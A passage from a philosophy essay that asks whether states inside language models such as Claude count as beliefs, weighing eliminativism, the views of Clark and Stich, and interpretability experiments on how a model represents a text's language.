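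In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for contents in activations, as the consumer test does, and argue that the leading theories of representation support attributing contents to language models. But they hold that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, a requirement no single state can meet. A language model acts by producing text, so the question is whether its text is consistent enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. They find the evidence from models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive.

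### Can many readers share a belief?

An eliminativist can accept nearly everything so far and still deny that networks have beliefs. Transformers contain distinct states that have contents and play causal roles, so Ramsey and colleagues were wrong to expect none. But each state serves a few local readers, and a belief is supposed to do much more. My belief that a letter is in Spanish explains why I say so when asked, why I get the Spanish dictionary and why I reply in Spanish. In the experiments on Claude, the model seemed to use one state to name the language of a Spanish passage and draw inferences from it, and another to go on writing in Spanish, so no single state had the whole role. Taking all the later layers together as one reader doesn't help, because so large a reader can recover almost anything from almost any state, and then no state counts as explicit.

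Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, would reject the demand for a single state. He thinks that beliefs describe the overall skills of a whole system, which may depend on many small networks that each handle a fragment of a task. Brain damage suggests that human knowledge is like this, since an injury can remove one part of what seemed to be a single ability, such as recognizing faces, and leave the rest. We don't conclude from such injuries that people never recognized anyone. Bogdan (2015) similarly denies that everyday talk about beliefs commits us to any definite architecture of the mind. But the argument was about distinct beliefs, and if a belief is only a pattern in what a whole system can do, it is hard to see how Clouseau's belief about the train could have caused his conclusion while his belief about the hotel did nothing.

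A better reply still treats beliefs as inner states, but requires only that a belief reach several consumers, not that it control everything that fits it. People also do many things that suit a fact without relying on a belief about it, as when a bilingual person continues in Spanish out of habit. So Claude's fluent Spanish may be a skill, and the state that led it to name the language and choose the currency is the better candidate for a belief that the passage is in Spanish. That state is distinct, since an experimenter can replace it without changing the rest of the network, and it is a representation for more than one component. Other propositions may have no such state, and a network could then behave as if it believed them only because it responds to many separate cues. On this reply, researchers have to test for beliefs one proposition at a time, by checking how many consumers a change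 to the relevant state affects.

The evidence for such states is still thin, because it comes from a few models and the words the researchers swapped stand for concepts rather than whole propositions. The reply also doesn't extend to stored beliefs. In the kangaroo example, a network has only weights that would produce a suitable state if someone asked, and the reversal results suggest that how the question is asked can matter a great deal.

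There may be no definite answer to whether these states are beliefs. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich came to doubt the inference from "common sense is wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs". If a few mistakes in a theory showed that the things it describes don't exist, almost nothing would exist, since every theory contains mistakes. But if no number of mistakes could show this, we could say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. He suspected that no correct theory of reference settles such cases, which would leave eliminativism neither true nor false. The state that makes Claude name the language of a passage is distinct and has several uses, as common sense expects of a belief, but the model has to recompute it for each text. On Stich's later view, there may be no fact that decides whether this state is a belief.
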